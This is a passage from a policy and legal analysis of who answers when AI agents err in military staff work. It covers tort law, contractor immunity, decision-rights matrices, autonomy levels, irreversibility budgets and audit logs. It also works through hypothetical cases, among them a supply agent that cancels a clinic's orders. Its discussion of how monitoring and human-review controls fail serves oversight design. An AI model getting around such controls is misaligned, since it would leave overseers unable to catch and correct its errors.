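NSPM-11 called for substantial follow-up policy, but little of it seems to have been published. A revision of the directive on autonomous weapons was due by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described it as still pending in July, and there has been no public sign of it since. A policy on governing AI in "national security systems" was due the same day, but it might not cover most staff work, because the legal definition of such systems generally excludes routine payroll,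 finance, logistics and personnel applications unless they are classified.

The software instruction does not list NSPM-11 among its references, and Tenaglia's guidance implements a 2025 order against "woke AI". Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to reach companies through contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

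### Suing the government

Suppose a maintenance section's agent copies inspection results from mechanics' notes into the vehicle records. It marks a truck's brakes as passed although the mechanic had failed them. The brakes give out near the base, injuring the soldier driving and a civilian cyclist.

The soldier cannot sue the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows people to sue the United States for negligence much as they would sue a private person. But in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court excluded injuries to service members that are "incident to service". This exception does not appear in the act, as Thomas (2025) complained in *Carter v. United States*.

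In November 2025 the court declined to hear Kari Beck's appeal, which gave it a chance to reconsider the rule. Beck had sued over the death of her husband, a serviceman, in a collision with a driver who later pleaded guilty to criminal negligence (Reason, 2025). *Feres* remains the law, though two justices from opposite wings of the court criticised it in *Beck v. United States* (Sotomayor and Thomas, 2025). Justice Sonia Sotomayor called it "a difficult decision to justify".

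The cyclist can sue, but the act covers negligence by government employees, and software is not an employee. The cyclist must therefore find an employee who was careless, such as a supervisor who never compared the agent's records with the mechanics' notes.

The act also protects "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve judgement about policy. A decision to use agents for maintenance records, based on weighing cost against accuracy, would probably qualify. Ignoring a rule that prescribes exactly what to do would not, because such a rule leaves no discretion. If a regulation required a mechanic to sign for the brakes before the truck left, and the section let the agent's entry replace the signature, the cyclist would have a much better case. Specific duties therefore help injured people as well as investigators, so an army may have a reason not to write them.

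### Suing the company

The soldier and the cyclist can both try suing the company that built the agent. Its main protection comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The contract required one that opened outwards. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is immune from state-law claims over a design defect if three conditions are met:

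1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

A company that sells a standard office agent will struggle to meet the first condition. The court said the defence would not generally cover a stock model, or an air conditioner for which the government had specified only the cooling capacity. An order for "an agent that updates vehicle records" resembles the air conditioner order. The company would have a stronger defence if the Army had required the agent to copy the last result in each note, and the agent had therefore recorded a pass when the mechanic wrote "brakes failed, lights passed". Some products that use models tuned to military requirements may be more like the helicopter hatch.

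NSPM-11 could unintentionally strengthen the defence. If officials must approve every material change, companies will argue that the government approved the design. Courts have been reluctant to count approval given without real review, so an official's acceptance of an update they don't understand should not be enough.

The duty to warn gives companies a reason to disclose what they know. The company that told the finance office about soldiers with the same surname would meet the third condition. But the condition covers only dangers the company knows of. A company that tests less has less to disclose, so it can benefit from its ignorance, as officers do under a standard of actual knowledge.

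In April 2026 the court refused to extend this protection to Fluor, a military contractor. Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, blew himself up there in 2016, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when he confronted Nayeb, sued Fluor. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. Nayeb had built the bomb with tools he checked out but did not need for his job, and Fluor had left him without an escort. Its supervisors had a "poor understanding" of who was meant to be watching him.

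Lower courts had dismissed *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* because it arose from combat activities under military command. In 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was a mistake. *Boyle* protects a contractor that did what the government told it to do, and Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor had been negligent.

*Hencely* narrows contractors' protection, mostly by removing a broad wartime immunity that several appeals courts had built on top of *Boyle*. Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) describes the result as an inquiry into the contractor's specific conduct. Suppliers who meet *Boyle*'s three conditions are still protected. The decision changes little at a base in Kansas, where the wartime immunity never applied.

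The Supreme Court's ruling matters more for a company that runs an agent at a headquarters in a war zone. If the contract requires a person to check every detention record and the company skips the check to save money, the wartime setting will not by itself block a lawsuit. The three dissenting justices feared that such cases would require courts to judge military decisions. That fear has some basis, because the company would probably argue that the Army had demanded too many records too fast. But a court can consider that defence without giving every careless contractor immunity. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could restore broader protection by statute.

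The injured soldier is worse off if the sergeant, rather than a contractor, built the maintenance agent. When a federal employee was careless on duty, the law generally substitutes the United States as the defendant, and *Feres* then blocks the claim. The soldier is left with only the model maker to sue, and its connection to the brakes is remote. An army that replaces a contractor's agent with its own may therefore remove the only party its injured soldiers could realistically have sued.

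None of this helps the thirty soldiers who missed promotions, because state negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage and usually does not compensate people for purely financial losses.

### Why selling is not commanding

Company managers can be superiors in international criminal law. In 2000 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, partly as the superior of employees who took part in the genocide. He could appoint and dismiss them, but the judges did not find that he had the same authority over other people in the area.

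A manager at an AI company could be a superior in the same way, but only over the company's own staff. Suppose the company's engineers run the army's detention records, learn that the list includes thirty innocent people, and knowingly help to keep them locked up. A manager who knew about this, or consciously disregarded clear information about it, and had the material ability to stop the engineers could be liable. The manager is not the superior of the officer who runs the camp, because the manager cannot give that officer orders or punish a refusal.

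For the same reason, selling a system does not normally put the vendor in command. A vendor that threatens to withdraw its software has leverage over the customer, but a fuel supplier can have similar leverage without being in command. If NSPM-11 works as intended, AI vendors will have less leverage than a fuel supplier has.

Sellers can still be guilty of helping with a crime. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied Zyklon B gas to concentration camps, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, because they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. The prosecution did not have to show that Tesch commanded the SS. The court acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, because he had no influence over the sales.

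### What a buyer has to write down

For most staff errors, the government's only realistic claim against a company is under the contract. The government can reject work that does not meet the requirements, demand repairs or end the contract. It may recover the extra cost of a replacement if the company defaulted, but it normally has to pay for the work already done if it ends the contract for its own convenience.

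These remedies depend on what the company promised. The government's standard terms for commercial purchases have long excluded consequential damages from defects in accepted products, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. If a faulty AI travel agent sends money to the wrong soldiers, the company might therefore have to refund the price of the agent but not cover those payments. The software instruction also makes "Other Transactions" a default way to buy software. These agreements fall outside most federal procurement rules, so they may lack even the standard protections unless someone writes them in.

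| Term the buyer needs | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| A maximum error rate and a way to measure it | The company replies that all AI models make mistakes |
| Notice and approval before the model changes | The office uses an agent it has never tested |
| Access to logs, including for investigators | The evidence stays on the company's servers |
| Prompt reports of faults found by other customers | The office discovers a known fault for itself |
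| A deadline for repairs, and a switch the office controls | The agent keeps paying the wrong people until the next release |
| Express liability for misdirected payments | The company refunds its fee and nothing else |
| The same duties for subcontractors | The integrator has promised things its model maker never agreed to |

The department's guidance covers only some of this. Under the Department of War instruction, contracts for hosted software should include incident reporting, continuous monitoring and help with moving to another supplier. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI project through the department's main process for buying software and compared it with an ordinary software project. They found weak or missing guidance on tracing models, noticing when performance declines and deciding when to retrain.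 Buyers have to fill these gaps themselves, and a small finance office is unlikely to have anyone who knows how.

A contractual error rate is useful only if the office can enforce it. Suppose the contract allows one wrong payment in 2,000, and the travel agent makes one in 200. The office audits 1,000 random payments each quarter and can claim a penalty if it finds three or more errors. An agent that met the contract rate would trigger the penalty only about 1.4 per cent of the time, while this one would trigger it about 88 per cent of the time. At ten minutes a payment, the audit would take one clerk about four weeks. That is a lot of work, but without it the company could dispute every complaint as an isolated case.

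The contract cannot remove the major's personal liability for payments the major certifies, though money recovered from the company would reduce the loss. Normally only a contracting officer, not the major, can change or enforce the contract, and that officer may work in another city and not know that two Garcias are missing their travel money. An office that reports faults only to the company's help desk may never use the contract rights it paid for.

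The supply sergeant has even less to rely on. The department's contract for GenAI.mil covers a platform and its models, and the vendor probably never promised that a sergeant's agent would correctly interpret the units in which a catalogue lists oil filters. The department could negotiate for templates that come with logging switched on and a low spending limit. An agent limited to $500 an order might still have misread the catalogue, but it would have needed someone's approval before buying 40 boxes.

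## Decision-rights matrices and the gaps they leave

A spending limit on the supply sergeant's agent is useful only if the supply section knows who may approve a larger order. Organisations often record this in a decision-rights matrix, a table that lists who may recommend, approve or carry out each type of decision, and who must be told about it. After an agent causes harm, investigators will probably look at this table first. It mostly records which post has which role in a decision. The tests of command responsibility can show what it leaves out, because they depend on what a person knew and could do.

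### What a matrix settles

The most common decision-rights matrix is called RACI, after the letters in its cells. Temple University's *What RACI Stands For* (2025) defines them for students. Responsible people (R) do the work. The accountable person (A) "ultimately owns the outcome", approves the work and makes the final decisions. Consulted experts (C) give advice, and informed people (I) only hear about progress and results.

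Several people can be responsible for a task, but only one should be accountable. This rule makes the table useful. If the logistics officer and the operations officer both want the last truck, anyone can look up who decides. If each is accountable for a different row, they can take the dispute to the superior they share. A clerk can also refuse an instruction from an officer who has no role listed for the task.

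"Accountable" has a narrower meaning in RACI than in Bovens's work. The A column is for an actor, but the table has no column for the forum that may question that actor and impose consequences.

An AI agent can hold an R (responsible), because it does work, but it can't hold an A (accountable). McDaniel (2026), in a post for the consultancy Gartner, argues that agents make the A a heavier burden because the person who holds it must answer for more output than people can easily check. The post cites a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, which the Financial Times attributed to an AI coding agent called Kiro. The company disputed the report and blamed the supervisors who had let the agent's code into production. A matrix assigns accountability in the same way, but that leaves open whether those supervisors had a fair chance of finding the fault.

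### Three frameworks for military AI

The Department of War's own guidance on dividing these duties, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, is for software teams and appears on its code.mil website. Under it, a team sets one of six levels of autonomy for each task it gives an agent. At level 0 the agent only offers advice. At level 2 it proposes a change, which a person reviews and applies. At level 4 it can submit a finished change, but a person decides whether to merge it into the product. At level 5 it releases changes by itself. This requires executive authorisation, and the guidance advises most teams against it. A programmer can use different levels within one working session, as long as the choice is explicit.

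Under the guidance, "the human who reviews and approves AI-generated work is accountable for it." For contractor teams, the chain of accountability runs through contracting officers, program managers and government technical leads, not the contractor's individual developer. The guidance also tells programs to decide in advance which approvals only government staff may give.

The guidance acknowledges that under this rule, the human in the loop provides "compliance theater, not assurance" if reviewers can't keep up with the output. The reviewer is still accountable in that case, which looks a lot like Elish's moral crumple zone. Teams are supposed to monitor the ratio of review to output, but the guidance doesn't assign that duty to anyone in particular.

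The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, starts from a different problem. Its paper *Lost in Definition* argues that vendors use "agentic AI" for anything from a chat assistant to a system that starts operations by itself, so buyers can't tell how much authority they are handing over. CSIS wants the government to label every such system with its place in the workflow, what it may start without approval, whether it works with people or with other agents, and who is responsible when it acts. Vendors would supply the same information on a sheet, and the most autonomous agents would have to pass the hardest tests.

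The authority tag would provide the breakdown missing from the GenAI.mil figures. The responsibility tag is less helpful. CSIS lists developers, operators, commanders and institutions as possible answers, and says responsibility is spread among the designers who set an agent's access, the commanders who limit its use and the institutions that set up oversight. This is probably true of most failures, but it restates the problem of many hands without giving a rule for choosing among these parties.

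Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, goes furthest in assigning duties. The paper's Agentic Military AI Governance Framework divides them among developers, procurement agencies, operational commanders, national regulators and international bodies, with a separate table for each group of safeguards. One safeguard is an "irreversibility budget", which limits how much an agent may do that is hard to undo. Each action a has a score ι(a) between 0, for something fully reversible, and 1, for something nobody can undo. The agent keeps a running total:

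total after t actions = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total reaches the budget, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. The developer builds the counter, the procurement agency checks that the agent can't get around it, the commander sets the budget, and the regulator sets standards for the scores.

This is much more precise than a column of letters, but it has not been tested in a real headquarters. Sahoo's worked example is a flight of eight surveillance drones, and Sahoo concedes that the metrics need calibration and that all the monitoring might overload operators. The operator is not one of the five actors, so the person who watches an office agent day to day would have no assigned duties.

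### Seven empty posts

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes how the Department of Defense has divided the work of putting such a framework into practice. The department's AI office, the CDAO, writes the guidance on responsible AI, and the services and defence agencies carry it out.

In 2023 the department authorised ten responsible-AI posts in that office. Only three were filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The office is unlikely to fill the others, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

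The department also has a council where its components are supposed to work out problems with responsible AI, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the GAO report at length, says that officials from four components ran into problems in those months that they thought the council could have helped with. For example, the Air Force had trouble finding out about other components' practices while it was building its own oversight. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter to define roles or set how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it might lapse a second time. The department agreed to write a charter and deal with the staffing, but it had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

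In 2022, GAO criticized DoD for leaving roles in its AI work undefined. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the CDAO's responsibilities were unclear to the rest of the department, and that this had caused confusion with the Chief Information Office.

CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, but they thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). A "use" is a scenario in which the department employs AI, so a single entry could cover one program or thousands of agents.

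GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI use each. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Ten cases are too few to show how common this is, and GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025, before GenAI.mil existed.

A division with three staff could not be expected to draw up matrices for individual supply offices, and the department's arrangements don't require it to. The division's vacancies matter more when two services disagree about who should test a shared agent, or when an office wants a sample matrix to copy. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department's six responsible-AI tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. An officer who ignores them may therefore not have breached any specific duty, and an inquiry would need to find such a breach.

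### A supply agent and a clinic

Suppose a supply centre on a large base handles requests from nine units and from a clinic under a separate medical command. Units often submit the same request twice, so the centre uses an AI agent to find and cancel duplicates. The agent proposes about 1,200 cancellations a day. A clerk approves them in a two-hour block each morning, which allows about six seconds for each.

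The lieutenant colonel in charge of the centre decided to use the agent and is its mission owner. The clerk is the operator. A contractor connected a commercial model to the supply system and is the developer. The base's network office hosts the agent and runs a help desk. They have agreed on this matrix:

| Task | Centre chief | Clerk | Agent | Contractor | Network office | Units and clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
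| Decide to use the agent | A, R | C | – | C | C | I |
| Find duplicate requests | I | A | R | – | – | – |
| Cancel them | I | A | R | – | – | I |
| Repair faults in the agent | I | C | – | A, R | C | – |
| Control the agent's network access | C | I | – | I | A, R | – |

At first, 0.5 per cent of the proposed cancellations are wrong, or six a day. The clerk catches half of them, so three valid requests are cancelled each day. Then the contractor installs an updated model, and the error rate rises to 2 per cent, or 24 a day. The clerk still catches half, so 12 valid requests are cancelled each day. Over ten days that makes 120, compared with 30 under the old model.

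The new model often mistakes a regular weekly order for a repeat of the previous one. The clinic orders infusion sets every week. On the tenth day it runs out and has to send patients to a hospital an hour away.

Every task in the table has exactly one A, so the matrix is sound by RACI's rule. Nobody has committed a crime, lost any property or certified a wrong payment.

### The clerk's six seconds

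The clerk is accountable for the cancellations but fails the test of effective control for nearly all of them. The clerk can reject a cancellation but can't pause the agent, reduce the number of cancellations it proposes or exempt the clinic. Only the network office can disconnect the agent, and that office has no authority over supply.

To check a cancellation properly, the clerk would have to open both requests and compare them. If that takes two minutes, checking a day's 1,200 cancellations would take 40 hours, and the centre would need five clerks who did nothing else. By the timing test, the clerk had real control over about 60 of them and nominal control over the rest.

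In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of a "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. The three Google DeepMind researchers want organisations to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors, but this clerk could not meet that standard with even one agent.

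The frameworks would have caught some of this. On the code.mil scale, an agent that proposes changes for a person to approve is at level 2, which the guidance describes as suitable for broad adoption, although it recommends that teams with more sensitive data start lower. The levels describe what an agent may do but not how often it acts. The guidance covers volume only in a separate warning about reviewers who can't keep up.

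An irreversibility budget would limit how many cancellations the agent could make before it had to stop. If each cancellation scored 0.01 and the chief set a budget of 5, the agent would stop after every 500. But Sahoo's scores depend on how hard an action is to undo, so a wrong cancellation would probably use no more of the budget than a correct one. The pauses would slow the damage but wouldn't show the chief which cancellations were wrong, and a chief who had to renew the budget twice every morning might raise it.

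### Who was supposed to know

No row in the matrix requires anyone to find out how well the agent works. The chief is marked "I" (informed) for cancellations, which means only that someone else should tell the chief about them.

Suppose that on the third day the clinic asks the help desk about its missing order. The help desk looks up the request, finds an approved cancellation and closes the query, so the question never reaches the supply centre. The chief is probably protected under the "had reason to know" standard, because no warning reached the centre. The chief is more exposed under "should have known", because a careful chief would have asked for a regular count of wrong cancellations.

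Constructive knowledge is therefore the test that exposes this gap. An investigator who applies it has to decide what the chief ought to have known, and because the matrix is no help, has to work out the chief's duty in hindsight. Writing the duty down beforehand would be fairer to everyone, including the chief.

### An update that nobody approved

The network office had checked the new model for security before the contractor installed it, but nobody had checked whether it could still recognise a duplicate. Under the matrix, the contractor was accountable for repairing faults, which didn't include upgrades. The chief was accountable for deciding to use the agent, but had made that decision months earlier about a different model.

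The relevant test is the duty to take reasonable measures, and the centre had one available that would have taken little effort. It could have run the new model on 500 old requests for which it already knew the right answer. If its rule had been to refuse any version that wrongly cancelled six or more, it would have had about a 93 per cent chance of refusing this update, and only about a 4 per cent chance of refusing a model no worse than the old one.

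The network office might reasonably think its security check was the government approval that NSPM-11 requires for such changes. The base would then have complied with the memorandum, but the clinic would still have run out.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

The clinic starts with 120 boxes of infusion sets in the base warehouse and uses ten a day, so its stock should last twelve days. But the centre has two other agents. One forecasts demand, and after four days without a completed order from the clinic, it halves the clinic's stock target to 60 boxes, the largest cut it is allowed to make. The other can move any stock above a unit's target, so it sends 20 of the clinic's remaining 80 boxes to another base. The last 60 run out on the tenth day.

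All three agents stayed within their permissions, so an inquiry that looks for a breach of duty at each step won't find one. Burak Oktenli, writing about weapons and cyber operations for the Modern War Institute, points out that a sequence of actions can cause harm even when each looks permissible, and that a control that checks them in isolation can't detect it. The same applies to a warehouse, and a matrix with one row per task has this flaw because it treats each action separately.

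What happened to the clinic's stock fits the code.mil guidance's definition of a cascading failure, in which agents treat another agent's flawed output as valid input. The guidance recommends checkpoints between agents. Tomašev and colleagues would prefer agents that stop and query an instruction that is technically allowed but doubtful in context. That would be welcome, but a supply officer can't rely on it today, and a forecasting agent has no obvious reason to doubt a fall in orders.

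If the agents can also start sub-agents, nobody can complete the table even in principle. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes chains of delegation between agents as "runtime artifacts", meaning they form only while the software runs. The paper recommends limiting the resources agents can reach, because listing everything they might do is so hard. In the clinic's case, the centre could bar all software from reducing medical stock unless a person agrees, and that rule would apply however many sub-agents were involved.

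*AI Identity* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that systems of many agents will remain "fundamentally unaccountable" until a protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised an action three or four delegations removed from them. No existing protocol can do this. But the conclusion is too strong for an office like this one, because a disciplinary inquiry doesn't need cryptographic proof. If the chief put all three agents to work, the chief can explain why they were able to change one another's figures. The missing proof would matter much more if the agents belonged to three organisations that each blamed the others.

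### Agents and people missing from the table

The clerk could have made the matrix wrong without telling anyone. Tired of clicking 1,200 times every morning, the clerk could have used a template to build an agent that approves any cancellation where the item numbers match. The matrix would still show a person approving cancellations, and the log would show the clerk's name.

Like the supply sergeant's captain, the chief now has effective control over an agent that nobody has mentioned. The result of the knowledge test may depend on whether anyone showed the chief that 1,200 approvals had taken four minutes.

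The clerk's agent is unlikely to appear on any outside list either. Federal agencies generally have to keep inventories of how they use AI, but the Department of Defense is exempt, as GAO noted in 2025. Even a thorough inventory would probably give the supply centre's system one entry and omit a shortcut like the clerk's agent.

A change of chief creates a different gap. Suppose the lieutenant colonel leaves after five days, when the agent has already removed 60 valid requests. Because the matrix lists posts rather than people, the successor takes over every A on arrival but doesn't automatically learn about the update or the missing orders. By analogy with the successor ruling, the new chief would not answer for the first 60 removals. The old chief might answer for them but can no longer restore the requests.

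*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. It separates ownership of an agent, which ties it to a responsible person, from delegation, which allows it to act for a limited time. In the paper's example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two dates. If the supply agent's permission expired on the day the old chief left, the new chief would have to find out what the agent does before renewing it. The centre would ship some duplicate orders in the meantime, but that is a minor drawback. Compulsory expiry dates would also eventually reveal the clerk's private agent, as long as renewal required someone else's signature.

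The clinic's director appears in the matrix only as someone to inform. Neither the director nor the chief has effective control over the other's staff, so the director can't order the centre to suspend the agent and the chief can't tell the clinic's staff to count their stock. The only officer above both may be a general who doesn't know either of them. If an allied battalion also draws its supplies from the centre, there may be nobody with disciplinary power over both sides. State responsibility will rarely help with a problem as small as a cancelled order of bandages. A shared service therefore needs a written agreement that gives its customers some power, such as a right to take their orders off the agent's list.

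### Why traceability is not accountability

The centre's logs might record the time of every cancellation, the version of the model and the name of the clerk. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, calls this traceability, a forensic record of how a system reached its output, and distinguishes it from accountability, which means that a human has to answer for the consequences. Filler is writing about lethal force, but the clinic's query shows the same difference. On the third day, the help desk had a complete record of the cancellation and used it as a reason to close the case.

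Filler accepts that logs are useful. An audit trail provides evidence needed to hold a commander to account, and it may be more objective than people's memory of a decision they made under stress. The log is also the best proof that the centre allowed six seconds for each approval, and without it the clerk would be a convenient person to blame.

A log can also mislead investigators by omitting where a task began. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one agent passes a task to a second, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request but not that the first agent started the task. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain. If the supply centre could do this for 900 of a day's 1,200 cancellations, it would score 75 per cent. Raising the score to 100 per cent would make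 an inquiry easier, but someone would still have to start it.

It is hard to say who would start an investigation into the clinic's shortage. The base commander could order one, and an inspector general could take up a complaint. But the usual triggers, such as lost property or an improper payment, are missing, and the matrix doesn't require anyone to report the shortage. A commander has a duty to submit crimes to the authorities, and applying that duty to the supply centre shows that the matrix has no row for what happens after a failure.

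Sahoo does provide for a mandatory review after a serious loss of control, to reconstruct the events, look for causes and assign accountability to particular actors. But a low control score triggers the review, and the score might stay high while a clinic ran out of supplies. The commander, who may be at fault, is also supposed to initiate it. Sahoo wants national regulators to conduct or oversee these reviews, but it isn't clear which American body would do so for a supply agent. The Pentagon's responsible-AI council could hardly do it, since it is a forum for collaboration and has gone months without meeting.

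Filler argues that accountability gaps around AI always come from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. This is persuasive for the clinic, where the centre and the base could have closed most of the gaps with a few emails, but less convincing for chains of sub-agents, which are hard to trace even for people who try. An institution can also be negligent even if no one person in it chose the result.

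### What extra rows can fix

A defender of matrices could reply that this one was simply incomplete. Nakrani, a practitioner who writes about AI workflows, would add five fields to RACI: the agent's level of autonomy, the data it may use, its effect on customers, the required evidence that it is safe, and the person who owns "rollback", or undoing its mistakes. The *Roles & Responsibilities (RACI) Card*, a sample matrix for teams that build agents, has a row for changes after launch. That row includes retesting whenever someone upgrades the model, and one person is accountable for it.

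That single row would probably have saved the clinic's infusion sets, so the defence is strong, though it works better for some gaps than for others.

| Gap | What the centre could add | How far it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk can't stop the agent | A right to suspend it, for whoever approves its work | Closes the gap if the software has a matching button |
| Nobody has to know the error rate | A weekly count that the chief must read and sign | Closes most of it |
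| Nobody approved the update | A retest on old requests before any new model starts work | Closes it |
| Permitted steps add up | One person who answers for the clinic's stock, whichever agents affect it | Helps, but access limits have to do the rest |
| An agent isn't registered | A duty to register every agent | Helps little unless the platform enforces it |
| The chief changes | Renewal of each agent's permissions by the successor | Closes most of it |
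| Another command or an ally depends on the agent | Rights for customers to opt out or demand a pause | Requires an agreement that the centre can't impose alone |
| Nobody investigates | A duty to report failures outside the centre | Helps only if some body has to act on the report |

The first four gaps are largely within the chief's own authority to fix. An unregistered agent is harder to deal with because a table can list only what its author knows about. The centre also can't create a body with power over its own chief, or give itself authority over another command. Those gaps need a decision by someone more senior, or a change to the platform.

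The software also has to give people the powers the matrix assigns them. An investigator should treat a matrix as the Čelebići judges treated formal appointments, and look at what people could actually do. If the new matrix gives the clerk a right to suspend the agent, but the network office never adds a button to do it, the clerk still can't suspend the agent.

More rows also mean more work for the people in them, and the clerk still has two hours. Suppose 50 of the day's 1,200 cancellations involve medical items. The clerk could check those properly in 100 minutes, which would leave about one second for each of the others. The centre would lose more printer paper but fewer infusion sets. That trade is sensible, but a clerk shouldn't have to make it alone. The chief should put it in writing and tell the units whose requests will get less attention.

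## Rival proposals for assigning accountability

Before the supply centre can add rows to its matrix, someone has to decide who should answer for what. Officers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether to hold the commander responsible for everything, name a responsible official, write limits into the software, or have the state pay compensation without establishing who was at fault. Most of them were thinking about weapons, so some of their proposals suit office work better than others.

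### The commander owns every act

Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, proposes the simplest rule. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, he wants the armed forces to organise AI agents into units under human commanders who own every authority and every risk. He uses this approach at home, where he commands dozens of agents that search for underpriced computer hardware.

Nichols argues that a commander can delegate a task to an agent but remains fully answerable for it. Like the lawyers who write of "digital subordinates", he calls agents subordinates, but he wants to make sure that "no human can hide behind what their agents did". Under his proposal, an inquiry would always start with the commander.

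Navies have long treated captains in a similar way. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan while its captain, Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin. Seven sailors died. The US Navy removed Benson from command that August but dropped its criminal case against him in 2019. The officer on watch, who had not called him as his orders required, pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. If an AI agent had been on watch, the Navy would have had nobody to charge in her place and might have faced more pressure to convict Benson.

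Nichols's evidence shows why punishing a commander regardless of fault may be unfair. He reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who tested an agent on difficult work might have no reason to expect it to fail at something easy. Nichols also thinks commanders who don't control a model's weights, the learned numbers that produce its behaviour, are less able to understand or trust it. The supply sergeant's captain doesn't control the weights and has never heard of the agent.

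It is also doubtful that the no-fault rule would make commanders more careful than a fault-based rule would. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of causing a serious error in a year if supervised carelessly, and a 15 per cent chance if supervised carefully. If commanders are removed after every serious error, careful supervision lowers their risk of removal by five percentage points. If only careless commanders are removed, and inquiries always identify them, it lowers the risk by 20 points. In this example, the no-fault rule gives a stronger incentive only if inquiries identify fewer than a quarter of the careless commanders whose agents cause serious errors.

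Fault may well be hard to establish where nobody keeps records. Nichols wants each unit to preserve its model versions, mission orders, agent taskings and human interventions. These records would make fault much easier to establish, which weakens the case for ignoring it.

A no-fault rule has one other advantage. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability also discourages people from doing risky things too often, while a negligence rule only encourages them to be careful each time. Commanders who expected to answer for every error might use fewer agents, though they have less freedom to do so in a department whose secretary expects everyone to use AI.

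Nichols could reply that his commanders would be well placed to own the risk. He proposes about six trial units, each with ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology. The rule seems fair for a commander with that much help. It would be fairer for the captain to have to explain what the section's agents did whether or not anyone was at fault, but to lose the post only for ignoring a warning or failing to ask an obvious question.

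### A named official for each function

Australia has adopted a less drastic rule. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) requires an identifiable defence official, called the Accountable Officer, to be accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions. The policy covers supporting functions as well as warfighting, and nobody can transfer accountability to a technology.

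The Accountable Officer changes as a system moves from one stage to the next, for example from acquisition into service. Officials must document each transfer, and the outgoing officer must first explain the system's risks, limitations and controls to the successor. Accountable Officers can delegate authority in writing but remain just as accountable. Everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution.

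If these rules had also applied to a change of major, they would have helped the major who took over the finance office on 1 June while its agent was still paying the wrong soldiers. The old major would have had to disclose the problem with shared surnames before leaving, and an inspector could have checked whether that conversation took place.

It is less clear how senior the named official should be. The policy's examples include capability managers and design authorities, who may oversee a system used across the force. If a hundred finance offices run the same AI travel agent, one capability manager could be accountable for all of them without hearing of the two Garcias. A major in each office would hear about them but couldn't change the product. Every component of the UK Ministry of Defence has now nominated a senior officer for AI, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork*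 (2025), but these officers are just as remote from a single payment.

An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, raises a more serious objection through the case of a commander who receives a recommended target from an ally's AI system at 2:47 in the morning. The commander has 90 seconds to decide and doesn't know whether to apply the ally's standard or Australia's. The essay argues that the March policy supplies principles but that published doctrine does not yet contain the operational standard for judging that commander.

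The essay is about targeting, but the same gap could exist in an office. Naming the major as Accountable Officer establishes who must explain a wrong payment, but not whether checking 40 of the day's 400 claims was enough. Unless someone sets a standard in advance, a superior will decide how many checks were enough after the money has gone missing, when 40 is likely to look too few.

Australia can still name the officers before it writes the standards, which would be better than leaving agents without a named officer until then. The essay suggests procedures that units could try now, such as flagging a recommendation if the model behind it has recently changed and requiring a second person to approve the riskiest decisions. A finance office could adopt both within a week, requiring a second signature for payments above a set amount.

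### Authority written into the system

A group of lawyers and engineers wants software to enforce limits on authority before an agent acts. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November, describe the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which they designed for companies and governments as well as armed forces. For a military office, it would work roughly like this:

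1. The defence organisation registers the agent as belonging to an identified legal person, in this case the organisation itself. A cryptographic fingerprint links the entry to the agent's identity and state, so an unauthorised change to the model should show up at the next check.
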